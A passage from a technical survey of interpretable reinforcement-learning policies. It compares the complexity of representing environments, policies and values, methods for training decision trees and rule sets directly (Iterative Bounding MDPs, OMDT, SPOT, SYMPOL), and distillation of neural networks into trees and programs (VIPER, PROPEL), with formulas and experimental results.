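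Whether a policy can be written briefly also depends on the language used to write it. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an environment whose dynamics have at most three straight-line pieces for each action, but whose optimal policy has exponentially many. A tree that compares the state with fixed thresholds needs at least one leaf for each piece of the policy. The dynamics essentially shift the binary digits of the state, so a language that could refer to those digits might describe the policy much more briefly.

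### When the policy is simpler than its value

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) construct two kinds of task to compare how hard it is to represent an environment, its optimal policy and its optimal values.

In the first, the state contains a logical formula. The agent either gives up at once, which earns 0.5, or sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the formula is true. Choosing the best first action requires determining whether any setting makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

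In the second, the state contains a logical circuit. Each action computes one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A simple optimal policy is to compute any gate whose inputs are ready, but predicting the reward requires evaluating the whole circuit.

| Task | Environment | Optimal policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy a formula | simple | NP-complete | NP-complete |
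| Evaluate a circuit | simple | simple | P-complete |

Something is "simple" if circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can compute it. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and experts doubt that parallel computation can make solving them much faster. This matters for neural networks because they compute mostly in parallel.

Feng and Zhong prove that a network with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can represent everything marked "simple" but none of the other entries. The result assumes that TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve, differs from NP for the first task and from P for the second. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) had earlier found a gap in complexity between environments and values, using circuits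 without majority-vote gates. Feng and Zhong point out that this gap disappears for ordinary networks, because they can take majority votes.

The second task shows that a policy can be easy to read even when its value is hard to compute. A reader could follow the rule for choosing gates without knowing whether the agent will be rewarded.

Feng and Zhong propose that environments are generally the easiest to represent and values the hardest. In four simulated robot tasks, networks of several sizes approximated the environment best, then the policy, then the values. But the order can differ in other tasks. For example, a robot that just has to press a button needs only a one-line policy, even if describing the busy building it works in would take an enormous model.

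### How much near-optimality helps

Some of these results concern exact optimality, but many designers would give up a little reward for a much smaller policy. The tree that compares the heights of a ball and a paddle needed 199 leaves, but 19 are enough if the designer groups the 100 possible heights into ten bands. The tree then errs only when the ball and paddle are in the same band, which hardly matters if the paddle is taller than a band.

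The formula task also has a tiny policy that does fairly well. A single leaf that always gives up earns at least half of the optimal reward. But if the reward for giving up were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same policy could earn as little as 1% of the optimum. To do better on every satisfiable formula, a policy would have to find an assignment that satisfies it. No family of polynomial-size policies can do this unless every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits. In the environments of Allender and colleagues, small policies cannot earn even 1% of the optimal reward.

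A designer therefore can't assume that a near-optimal policy will be small. What matters is which mistakes the small policy makes, and an exact formula gives their total cost:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

The inner bracket is the return the agent loses by taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. A simpler policy does well if its mistakes lose little return or if it rarely reaches the states where it makes them. Small losses add up when the agent repeats a mistake. In the four-cell grid, going right once in the top-right cell loses only 0.99, because the agent can still go down on the next move. An agent that starts in the top-left cell and goes right forever loses 98.01.

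### Do many good policies imply a simple one?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make a more optimistic argument about ordinary prediction. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If this set is large, they argue, it probably contains a simple model.

The simplest theorem assumes that the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 contains a good one with at least 99% probability. But real simple models, such as small trees, are not a random sample. A second theorem instead assumes that the error changes only gradually as the model changes, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. Under these assumptions, the larger the Rashomon set is, the more good simple models there must be.

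Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. As a rule of thumb, they suggest running several very different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. Rudin and colleagues repeat this advice in their list of challenges, and it comes close to the quick test they wanted for interpretable policies.

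The theorems assume independent examples from a fixed distribution, but an agent's actions determine which states it sees. There seems to be no published version for sequential tasks, though part of the argument carries over. The earlier bound of ε/(1 − γ)² on a mistaken forecast also limits the difference in return between two policies, where ε is the share of time that one of them spends in states where they disagree. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 out of a possible 100 requires the policies to disagree no more than 0.01% of the time. Requiring every good complex policy to have a simple policy that close to it is a very strong condition.

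Good policies can be extremely rare even in tasks that have a simple solution. In a corridor of 100 cells where the agent can move in four directions and has to go right in every cell to reach the reward, only one of about 10⁶⁰ policies works: "always go right". This doesn't contradict the theorems, which show only that a simple good model exists when there are many good models. But in long tasks a single wrong action can make the agent fail, so there may be too few good policies for the argument to apply.

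The rule of thumb is also less reliable for agents. Several algorithms may earn the same return because none of them has found the reward.

### What a usable theorem would look like

A designer needs a theorem that relates size to return. For a class of tasks with measurable properties θ, it would bound the smallest loss of any policy of size at most k:

$$\min_{\pi:\ \text{size}(\pi)\le k}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big) \le f(k, \theta)$$

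In the four-cell grid, we can calculate this loss exactly. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell, the optimal policy earns 99.00 on average. The best one-leaf tree earns 49.75, a loss of 49.25, and the best two-leaf tree has no loss.

For larger tasks, the designer would have to be able to calculate the function f from a map or a simulator before solving the task. The function would also have to give a meaningful guarantee at sizes that people can read, perhaps fifteen to sixty leaves, where "size" covers the whole policy rather than just its depth. The theorem should also allow for chance. A matching lower bound would help, because the designer would then know when to stop looking for a smaller policy.

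The maze theorem comes closest to meeting the first requirement, because anyone can count the obstacles on a map. But it covers only exact optimality, and the trees it constructs have too many leaves. The scheduling theorem relates loss to size, but its constants depend on the unknown optimal values, and its guarantee is vacuous for policies small enough to read. Allender and colleagues show that an environment with a short description can require an enormous policy, so θ has to include more than the length of that description.

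The formula for the loss from mistakes suggests what to check. A small tree loses little reward if the best action changes at only a few boundaries, or if choosing the wrong side of most boundaries is rare or loses little reward. In the ball-and-paddle task, for instance, the exact boundary has 100 steps, but a tree can safely ignore most of them. However, measuring these losses requires the optimal Q-values, so the designer would first have to solve the task at least approximately, perhaps with a neural network.

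Knowing that a good small policy exists would not make it easy to learn. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* proves that an agent can have a good representation of the solution and still need an impractical amount of experience to find it.

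## Training an interpretable policy directly from reward

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the reward. This does not work for an ordinary decision tree. In the four-cell grid, any threshold on x between 0.5 and 1.5 gives the same policy, so a slight adjustment has no effect on the reward. The choice between testing x and testing y has no intermediate values, so it cannot be adjusted slightly. Many designers avoid the problem by training a neural network and copying it into a tree. The alternative is to optimise the tree itself for reward.

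### Making the agent pay for each test

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) shows how standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn a decision tree. The method wraps the original task in a larger one that hides the features from the agent. At each step, the agent either takes an action from the original task or tests a feature, for example by checking whether x is at most 1.

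The state of the larger task contains the real features and a known range for each. A test narrows one range and changes nothing else. An ordinary action changes the real features as usual and resets every range to its full width. An agent that starts in the top-left cell of the grid might proceed like this:

| Step | Cell | Known range of x | Known range of y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test whether x is at most 1 |
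| 2 | Top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | go right |
| 3 | Top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test whether x is at most 1 |
| 4 | Top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down |

If the agent's choices depend only on the known ranges, they define a decision tree. To extract it, a program starts with the full ranges and looks up the agent's choice. If the choice is a test, the program writes a node and repeats the process for each answer. If it is an ordinary action, the program writes a leaf. For the agent above, this gives the one-test tree.

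A neural network can make the choices during training, since the extracted tree reproduces them exactly and can replace the network afterwards. But the designer has to hide the real features from the network, because one that could see x and y would not need to test anything, and there would be no tree to extract.

Topin and colleagues apply a small penalty for each test, which favours trees that need fewer tests. They also give tests their own discount factor, close to 1, so that testing barely discounts later rewards. A designer can limit the tree's depth by forbidding further tests after a set number in a row.

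They tried the method on three small tasks, with 50 runs each. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, trees of depth two averaged between 198.7 and 200. In a crafting task with seven items, the trees scored at or near the optimum and were about four levels deep, compared with about six for trees copied from a trained or optimal policy.

### A tree as a policy without memory

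Kohler and colleagues showed that Topin's method amounts to solving a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. The observation consists of the known ranges of the features, while their actual values are hidden.

The agent must also be memoryless and deterministic, always making the same choice for the same observation. If it remembered what it had learned before its last move, its next action would depend on more than a path through the tree. In most tasks with a hidden state, the best policies use memory, so this requirement rules out the usual solutions.

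For their analysis, Kohler and colleagues use a single discount factor and a fixed reward for each test, which may be positive. Take the grid with a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a test reward of 0.5. Once it reaches the goal, an agent with the one-test tree alternates between a test worth 0.5 and a move worth 1:

$$V_{\text{goal}} = \frac{0.5 + 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 74.87$$

From the bottom-left or top-right cell, the agent makes one test and one move to reach the next cell, which has value 74.87, so the value of either starting cell is 0.5 + 0.99² × 74.87 ≈ 73.88. The same calculation, with 73.88 in place of 74.87, gives the value of the top-left cell.

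| Starting cell | One-test tree | Always go down | Test forever | Toss a coin between right and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 72.91 | 0 | 50 | 97.04 |
| Top right | 73.88 | 99 | 50 | 98.02 |
| Bottom left | 73.88 | 0 | 50 | 98.02 |
| Goal | 74.87 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 73.89 | 49.75 | 50 | 98.27 |

The same tree earns 99.00 on average in the real grid. It scores lower here because half of the agent's steps are tests.

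The table illustrates two results about hidden-state tasks that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan published in 1994. One is that the best memoryless policy may be random. An agent that chooses between right and down with equal probability never needs to test, because it soon makes the correct move by chance and neither move takes it out of the goal. An algorithm that can learn random policies may therefore settle on this one. If the policy is then made deterministic by keeping only the more likely move, it always takes the same action and has a value of 49.75.

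The other result is that the memoryless policy with the best average need not be the best from every starting point. In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best from every state, so Q-learning can improve its estimates one state at a time. In the wrapped grid, an agent that starts in the top-right cell would earn 99 by always going down, but only 73.88 with the tree. From either cell on the left, always going down earns nothing.

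The value of an observation therefore depends on the agent's policy. Before any test, the agent could be in any of the four cells, and its policy affects how often it is in each. If the agent changes its choice for one observation, the values of the others change too. An agent that spends nearly all its time in the goal earns 1 per step by going down and about 0.75 per step by testing first. It can easily learn from this that testing isn't worthwhile, even though without tests it would never reach the goal from two of the four cells.

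Some of this difficulty comes from how Kohler and colleagues treat the tests. If each test took no time and carried a small penalty c, as in the original method, the one-test tree would be worth about 99.00 − 100c. It would beat the coin toss whenever c was below about 0.007.

### How often training finds the tree

Kohler and colleagues tested six algorithms on the wrapped grid. Three were standard: Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, and policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The other three were asymmetric versions, which use the hidden state only during training. Topin and colleagues had used the same idea, training a second Q-function that takes the real features as input and supplies the learning targets for the first.

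Each algorithm ran 100 times at each of 100 test rewards between 0 and 1. The one-test tree is the best deterministic policy over nearly all of that range, but no algorithm found it reliably. The most common result was a policy that always takes the same action, though asymmetric Q-learning and Sarsa found the tree more often than their standard versions did.

The researchers then fixed the test reward at 0.5 and tried many combinations of learning rate, exploration and other settings, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the one-test tree in about 3% of runs. When the agent could observe its cell, Q-learning found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs.

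These percentages are averages that include many poor settings. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the tree in all ten runs, while policy gradient found it in four. Direct training can therefore work on the grid, but each asymmetric algorithm had 768 combinations of settings, so a perfect score over ten runs by the best combination is less impressive.

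Kohler and colleagues also repeated the CartPole experiment, trying several options where the original paper left out details. Their best version averaged 139 out of 200, while the same algorithm averaged about 199 in the original. A few runs produced good trees, with scores of up to 175, but the most common trees repeated one action or one test forever. This experiment used no discounting, and each test raised or lowered the reward by only 0.01, so the much lower return caused by testing in the grid cannot fully explain the failures.

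Training did succeed on a classification task with four data points, where all three standard algorithms consistently found the best tree. The agent can test x or y before it guesses a point's label, and the next point is random whatever the guess. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets up classification in the same way. With this setup, a given set of known ranges always implies the same probabilities for the hidden point. The ranges therefore contain everything relevant, and the task is an ordinary MDP.

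Kohler and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is the most likely reason for the failures on the grid. The evidence is consistent with this, including the better results from the asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa. But both of their comparisons change two things at once. An agent that can see its cell also does not need to learn when to test, which makes its task easier. In the classification task, no action has any later consequences, which also makes learning easier.

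A cleaner experiment would keep the tests and the delayed reward but hide nothing relevant. For example, the agent could work through several numbered stages, with new random features at each stage and a reward only at the end. If it could always see the stage number, the known ranges would again contain all the information it needed. Failure on such a task would suggest that the hidden state is not the main problem.

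### What is proved about the difficulty

Kohler and colleagues explain why training is hard by citing Littman's 1994 theorem that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a hidden-state task is NP-hard, even when all the transitions and rewards are known.

The theorem does not show that the wrapped tasks are hard, because it covers hidden-state tasks in general and the wrapped tasks are a special kind that could be easier. It also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the task, so it cannot explain a failure on four cells. The wrapped grid has nine possible observations and six choices for each, so a computer could try all 6⁹, or about 10 million, deterministic policies.

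How hard the wrapped tasks are to solve depends on what the agent can test and the penalty for each test. If it can test every feature without penalty and the tree may be any size, the problem is easy. Standard planning finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, and some tree can represent that policy, though it may be unreadable.

Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard even for classification if each test carries a penalty. Hyafil and Rivest proved this in 1976 for trees that identify an object with the fewest tests on average. If the penalty is small, the best tree is the one that identifies each object with the fewest tests on average. A labelled dataset is easy to rewrite as an MDP with one state per example, so a fast method that found the best tree for every MDP would also solve Hyafil and Rivest's problem.

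Training did succeed on classification, but the experiment had only four points and two features. With one threshold per feature, each feature has three possible ranges (full, lower and upper), so two features give nine observations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Planning takes polynomial time in the number of observations, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features, which remains an obstacle even without hidden state.

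Finding the best tree can be hard even with few observations if the agent cannot test some of the features. One example uses a logical formula that is true only when all its clauses, such as "A or not B or C", are true. Each episode starts with a random clause and goes through the variables in order, with the agent setting each to "true" or "false". The agent earns 1 as soon as a choice makes its clause true. Tests carry no penalty, and rewards are undiscounted. The agent can test which variable it has reached but not which clause it has. Its tree must therefore give each variable the same value whatever the clause, so it can earn the reward every time only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. Finding the best tree would then solve a standard NP-complete problem, even though the number of observations grows only with the square of the number of variables.

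These are worst-case results, but they mean that unless P equals NP, a practical method has to give up speed, the guarantee of finding the best tree, or some generality.

### Planning with a known model

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) introduces OMDT, which finds the best decision tree policy of a given depth. OMDT is slow, and it works only when a complete list of states, transition probabilities and rewards is available.

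It builds on a standard way of solving an MDP as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The variable $x_{s,a}$ is the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises the total reward

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a)$$

subject to the condition that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there:

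$$\sum_{a} x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. In the four-cell grid with equally likely starting cells, the one-test tree gives totals of 0.25 for each cell on the left, 0.4975 for the top-right cell and 99.0025 for the goal. Only the goal gives a reward, so 99.0025 is also the average return.

Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables for the feature and threshold at each node and the action at each leaf. Further constraints set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree selects action $a$ in state $s$. The tree uses the whole state as input and finishes all its tests within one step, so there is no hidden state and no need to choose a reward for tests.

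A commercial solver then searches for better trees and, given enough time, proves that no better tree of that size exists. For a small version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses slippery ice, it proved that no tree of depth two earns more than 0.37 at γ = 0.99. This kind of result shows exactly how much a size limit reduces return in a single environment. In 8 of the 13 environments tested, trees with seven tests did nearly as well as the best policy of any size.

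The proof can take a very long time, because the solver's running time may grow exponentially with the size of the program. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores et al., 2025) reports that the method was practical for about 1,000 to 10,000 states. In some larger environments, such as tic-tac-toe, it took hours to outperform a tree copied from another policy.

Xiong and colleagues' method, SPOT, breaks the problem into smaller ones. It calculates the value of each state under the current tree, holds those values fixed, and searches for the tree that chooses the best next actions according to them. It then recalculates the values for the new tree and repeats the search. While the values are fixed, the shared tree is the only link between states, so the search only has to branch on the tree's variables, and several processors can share the work.

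This faster method has a weaker guarantee. Each search can find the best tree for the fixed values, but the sequence of searches is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if some tree of the chosen size is optimal for the whole task, so that the size limit does not reduce performance. If a designer accepts some loss in performance for a smaller tree, the guarantee no longer applies, because the best tree for the old values may not be the best tree overall. In the experiments, Xiong and colleagues also stopped each search after five minutes and kept the best tree found so far, so individual searches may have missed the best tree even for the fixed values.

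SPOT did better than OMDT on five of nine tasks and worse on four. The tasks had 256 to 7,958 states, and the comparison used trees of depth three and an hour of computing. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five tasks, tied on one and did worse on three. The largest gain was on a model of the FireWire network protocol, where the normalised return rose from 0.05 with OMDT to 0.64. But the same starting procedure lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.65 in a game where a tiger hunts an antelope. These results do not support the paper's claim that the combined method "consistently outperforms" OMDT, though it was much better on a few tasks.

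### Training a tree of fixed shape

When the states can't all be listed, a designer can fix the shape of a decision tree and learn its contents by trial and error. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SYMPOL.

The tree starts with seven full levels of tests. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature and tests the feature with the highest score. When the agent acts, these choices are all-or-nothing, as in any decision tree. To calculate how to adjust the scores and thresholds, the algorithm uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the choices as if they were gradual so that there is a gradient to follow. The tree is the actor, which chooses actions, and a neural network is the critic, which estimates how good the outcomes are during training. The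 agent does not need the critic after training, so the network does not make the finished policy harder to read.

Small changes near the top of a tree can redirect many states at once, which makes training unstable. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on. After training, they remove tests whose outcomes follow from earlier tests, which leaves the policy unchanged. The pruned trees average about 50 nodes, including leaves.

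An older approach trains a "soft" tree, in which each node can mix several features and every state partly follows both branches. Engineers then harden it into an ordinary tree so that people can read it. The average scores below show how much hardening can reduce performance. Higher scores are better in every task.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
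| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −77 | −205 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −124 | −221 | 241 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | −4 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −310 | −1,343 | −191 |

In CartPole, the soft tree scores the maximum of 500, but its readable version scores only 128. The SYMPOL tree has no such gap because the agent runs the same tree that was trained. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) also has a conversion step, which extracts logical rules from the trained model, and it describes these rules as close approximations of that model. If the agent keeps running the trained model, the rules are a post-hoc explanation.

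SYMPOL is not guaranteed to find the best tree. The gradient it follows is not the true gradient of the reward, so even a tree that has stopped improving may not be the best among similar trees. When a tree does badly, as in LunarLander, the designer cannot tell whether training failed or no tree of that size would do well. OMDT could in principle answer this for a small task, but it needs a list of every state, which is impossible for LunarLander because its positions and speeds are continuous.

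The designer also has to choose the tree's shape in advance. Kohler and colleagues point out that a tree that is too small may exclude every good policy, while one that is too large may need pruning. They still recommend fixed-shape trees and imitation over further work on the hidden-state approach.

Marton and colleagues show why a readable policy is useful. They trained an agent with a decision-tree policy to cross a small grid where the lava and the goal were always in the same places. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree had suggested it would. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included tests for the goal.

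### Adding up rules

Another option is to replace the tree with a set of separate if-then rules. In Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, each action has its own list of rules, and each rule adds a fixed weight to the action's estimated value when its conditions hold:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_{a,i}\, \phi_{a,i}(s)$$

The condition $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if not, and $\beta_{a,i}$ is its weight. The agent takes the action with the highest total weight. In the grid, two rules would be enough: "if x is at most 1, add 1 to right" and "if x is more than 1, add 1 to down". These weights rank the actions correctly, although they are not the actions' true values.

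During training, the algorithm repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, searches for a new rule that corrects errors the remaining rules make, and recalculates all the weights. It keeps the replacement only if the fit improves. Either way, the number of rules stays the same.

The paper's first theorem states that the optimal value function satisfies its own update equation. This follows from the definition of optimal values and is true of every MDP. The theorem does not show that a short list of rules can approximate those values, or that replacing rules one at a time will find such a list.

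In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use rules as the actor and train them with a neural critic. SYMPOL also pairs an interpretable actor with a neural critic. They report that their method matched or beat representative neural and symbolic methods across seven environments, but these results do not bound how far the learned rules fall short of the best ones.

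Rules are also harder to interpret together than separately. With four actions and ten rules for each, a reader may have to check 40 conditions and compare four totals to predict a single move, whereas a path through a tree of depth seven takes seven tests. Each rule is in effect a very small tree, so the hardness results of Bassan and colleagues for ensembles apply here. A designer who chooses rules because each is easy to read may therefore end up with a policy whose decisions are hard for even a computer to explain.

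## Training a neural network first and copying it into an interpretable policy

Distillation avoids the difficulties of direct training by copying a trained neural network into a readable policy. As long as the copy replaces the network, the agent is explainable by design, and the explanation stays true even where the copy and the network disagree. Those disagreements can still make the agent perform worse, so a guarantee for distillation has to be about the copy's return.

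Anyone who replaces the network with a copy also has to repeat every test on the copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network to play a simplified version of Pong and copied it into a tree with 31 nodes. Both got the maximum score. An automatic prover then found a case in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss it. The network did not fail in this case. The researchers added one check at the top of the tree to select a safer action in that case, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

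### Copying a network with VIPER

Their method, VIPER, needs the trained network and its Q-values. Each round has four steps:

1. An agent plays several episodes. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. For every state the agent visits, the program records the action that the network would take there. It keeps the records from all earlier rounds.
3. The program draws a training set from the records, favouring states where a mistake is costly.
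4. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to this set, adding one test at a time.

After the last round, the program keeps the tree that did best in testing.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network never visits, and it needs to learn what to do there. This idea comes from DAgger, an algorithm introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). VIPER adds the third step, which gives each state the weight

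$$w(s) = V^{\text{net}}(s) - \min_a Q^{\text{net}}(s,a)$$

The weight is the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and then following the network. In Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far away and becomes large just before the ball reaches the paddle.

The weights make the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. But Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and 769 nodes are too many for a person to read. Their tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

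### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers episodes of T steps without discounting. Written in terms of total reward J, it states that

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{net}}) - T\varepsilon_N - \tilde{O}(1)$$

- $\hat{\pi}$ is the best of the policies from N rounds, and $\pi_{\text{net}}$ is the network's policy.
- $\varepsilon_N$ is the training loss. It is the lowest average loss per step that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all N rounds. A policy's loss in a state is roughly w(s) if it disagrees with the network and zero if it agrees.
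- $\tilde{O}(1)$ is a remainder that grows with T only through logarithms.

The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if N is about $\ell_{\max}^2 T^2 \log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in one state.

The bound can grow faster than linearly in T because $\varepsilon_N$ can also grow with T. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, each step presents a new random situation, and every available tree disagrees with the network in 1% of situations. In one version of the task, a wrong action forfeits the reward for that step and all later ones, as when a robot falls over. In the other, a wrong action forfeits only that step's reward.

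| Steps T | $\varepsilon_N$ if a mistake is final | Loss $T\varepsilon_N$ | $\varepsilon_N$ if a mistake costs 1 | Loss $T\varepsilon_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.372 | 37.2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.901 | 901 | 0.01 | 10 |

If a decision tree agrees with the network 99% of the time but earns no reward after its first mistake, doubling the episode from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the reward it loses. The tree loses over a third of the reward in 100 steps and 90% of it in 1,000.

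The theorem does not cover VIPER's trees. It requires a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, and so has no misleading local minimum, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees have no such loss. The theorem also requires an impractical number of rounds, roughly 100 million if $T$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are both 100, while the Pong experiment used 80.

Some of the growth with T is avoidable if the policy class contains the network's policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that copying from n recorded episodes then loses at most about R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The copying method has to penalise each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right action, and the policy has to be deterministic and the same at every step.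 The bound is small for small trees. With seven tests chosen from 100 possibilities and four actions, there are about 7 × 10¹⁸ trees, but the logarithm of that number is only 43. However, so small a class rarely contains the network's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical, even for imitation learning in general, to assume that the class contains the policy being copied.

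### Which mistakes the weights miss

Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the closer copy of the network is the worse policy. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has 30 steps. A reward of 29.5 is nine squares to the right. A side door eight squares to the left leads to a reward of 30, and the corridor ends one square beyond the door. The network goes left and takes the door. If the only policies simple enough to use are "always go left" and "always go right", the first copies the network more closely but earns less, because it walks past the door to the dead end.

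A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in nine of the ten squares it visits, but it passes the door and earns no reward. A policy that always goes right agrees in only one of its ten squares but earns a reward of 29.5. The researchers use the example to show that the better policy can be identified by the actual reward lost through each mistake, rather than by how often a policy agrees with the network.

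Copying with VIPER's weights, however, also produces the wrong policy here. Each square's weight depends on its worst action, and trying to go down where there is no door ends the episode. Every square from the start to the door therefore has a weight of 30, so weighted copying still yields "always go left". The theorem still holds, because $\varepsilon_N$ is 1 and the bound allows a loss of 30, the entire reward.

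### Copying a network into a program

A copy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a program with similar outputs. The designer supplies a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. The sketch in this paper allows if-then-else statements that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard formula that sets an output from the current gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the reading is changing.

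The search repeatedly tries programs similar to the current one and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. As in DAgger, the current program also drives the car, and the situations it encounters are added to the training data. One resulting program for the accelerator uses two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise.

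The programs were slower than the network, with lap times of 62 seconds against 54 on one track and 159 against 110 on a harder one. But they finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. Without the program's own driving data, the search found no program in twelve hours that could complete a lap.

Copying a network more closely may make the program much longer without improving its performance much. In *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), four rounds of copying produced a short program that could swing up a pendulum. By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols and resembled the network more closely, but it performed only slightly better. Even the short program contains the cosine of the exponential of a sign function, which is a roundabout way to switch between about 0.93 and −0.91.

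### Alternating between the network and the program

If no program can copy the network well, a single round of copying produces a bad program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, propose PROPEL, which alternates between training a network and copying the result into a program. It holds the current program fixed and trains a network to correct it, adding the network's output to the program's. It then searches for the program that best imitates the combination (the "projection" step) and starts the next round from that program.

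Their theorem compares the programs from K rounds with the best program in the language, $\pi^*_{\text{prog}}$:

$$J(\pi^*_{\text{prog}}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_k)\right] = O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\varepsilon} + \beta\right)$$

The left-hand side is the average regret, which is how much less return the programs get on average than the best program. On the right, σ² bounds the variance of the estimated gradients and β bounds their bias. The projection error ε is the distance between the program that the search finds and the closest possible program. Projection errors do not build up over the rounds, but running more rounds does not remove them. If σ is 1, β is 0 and ε is 0.01, the bound is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1, ignoring the constant factor.

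Unlike VIPER's theorem, this one holds even if the language contains no good copy of the network. A poor language lowers the return of the best program but doesn't enlarge ε. But the theorem assumes that the average of two policies earns at least the average of their returns. This fails if a car can pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of steering left and steering right is driving straight into it. The set of programs must also contain such averages. Verma and colleagues suggest choosing between programs at random, but then the user has several programs to read. Nobody can measure ε in a large language, because that requires knowing the closest program.

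In the experiments, PROPEL produced better trees than VIPER. The table gives median lap times over 25 runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets.

| Track | Network | Tree from VIPER | Tree from PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 s (24%) | 83.6 s (24%) | 78.3 s (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 s (40%) | 110.6 s (40%) | 109.8 s (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | no median, most crashed (92%) | no median, most crashed (92%) | 236.0 s (36%) |

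The comparison favours PROPEL because it started from a slow but safe handwritten controller, while VIPER copied networks that often crashed. When PROPEL started from those networks, it also failed on several tracks.

### Copying from a fixed set of records

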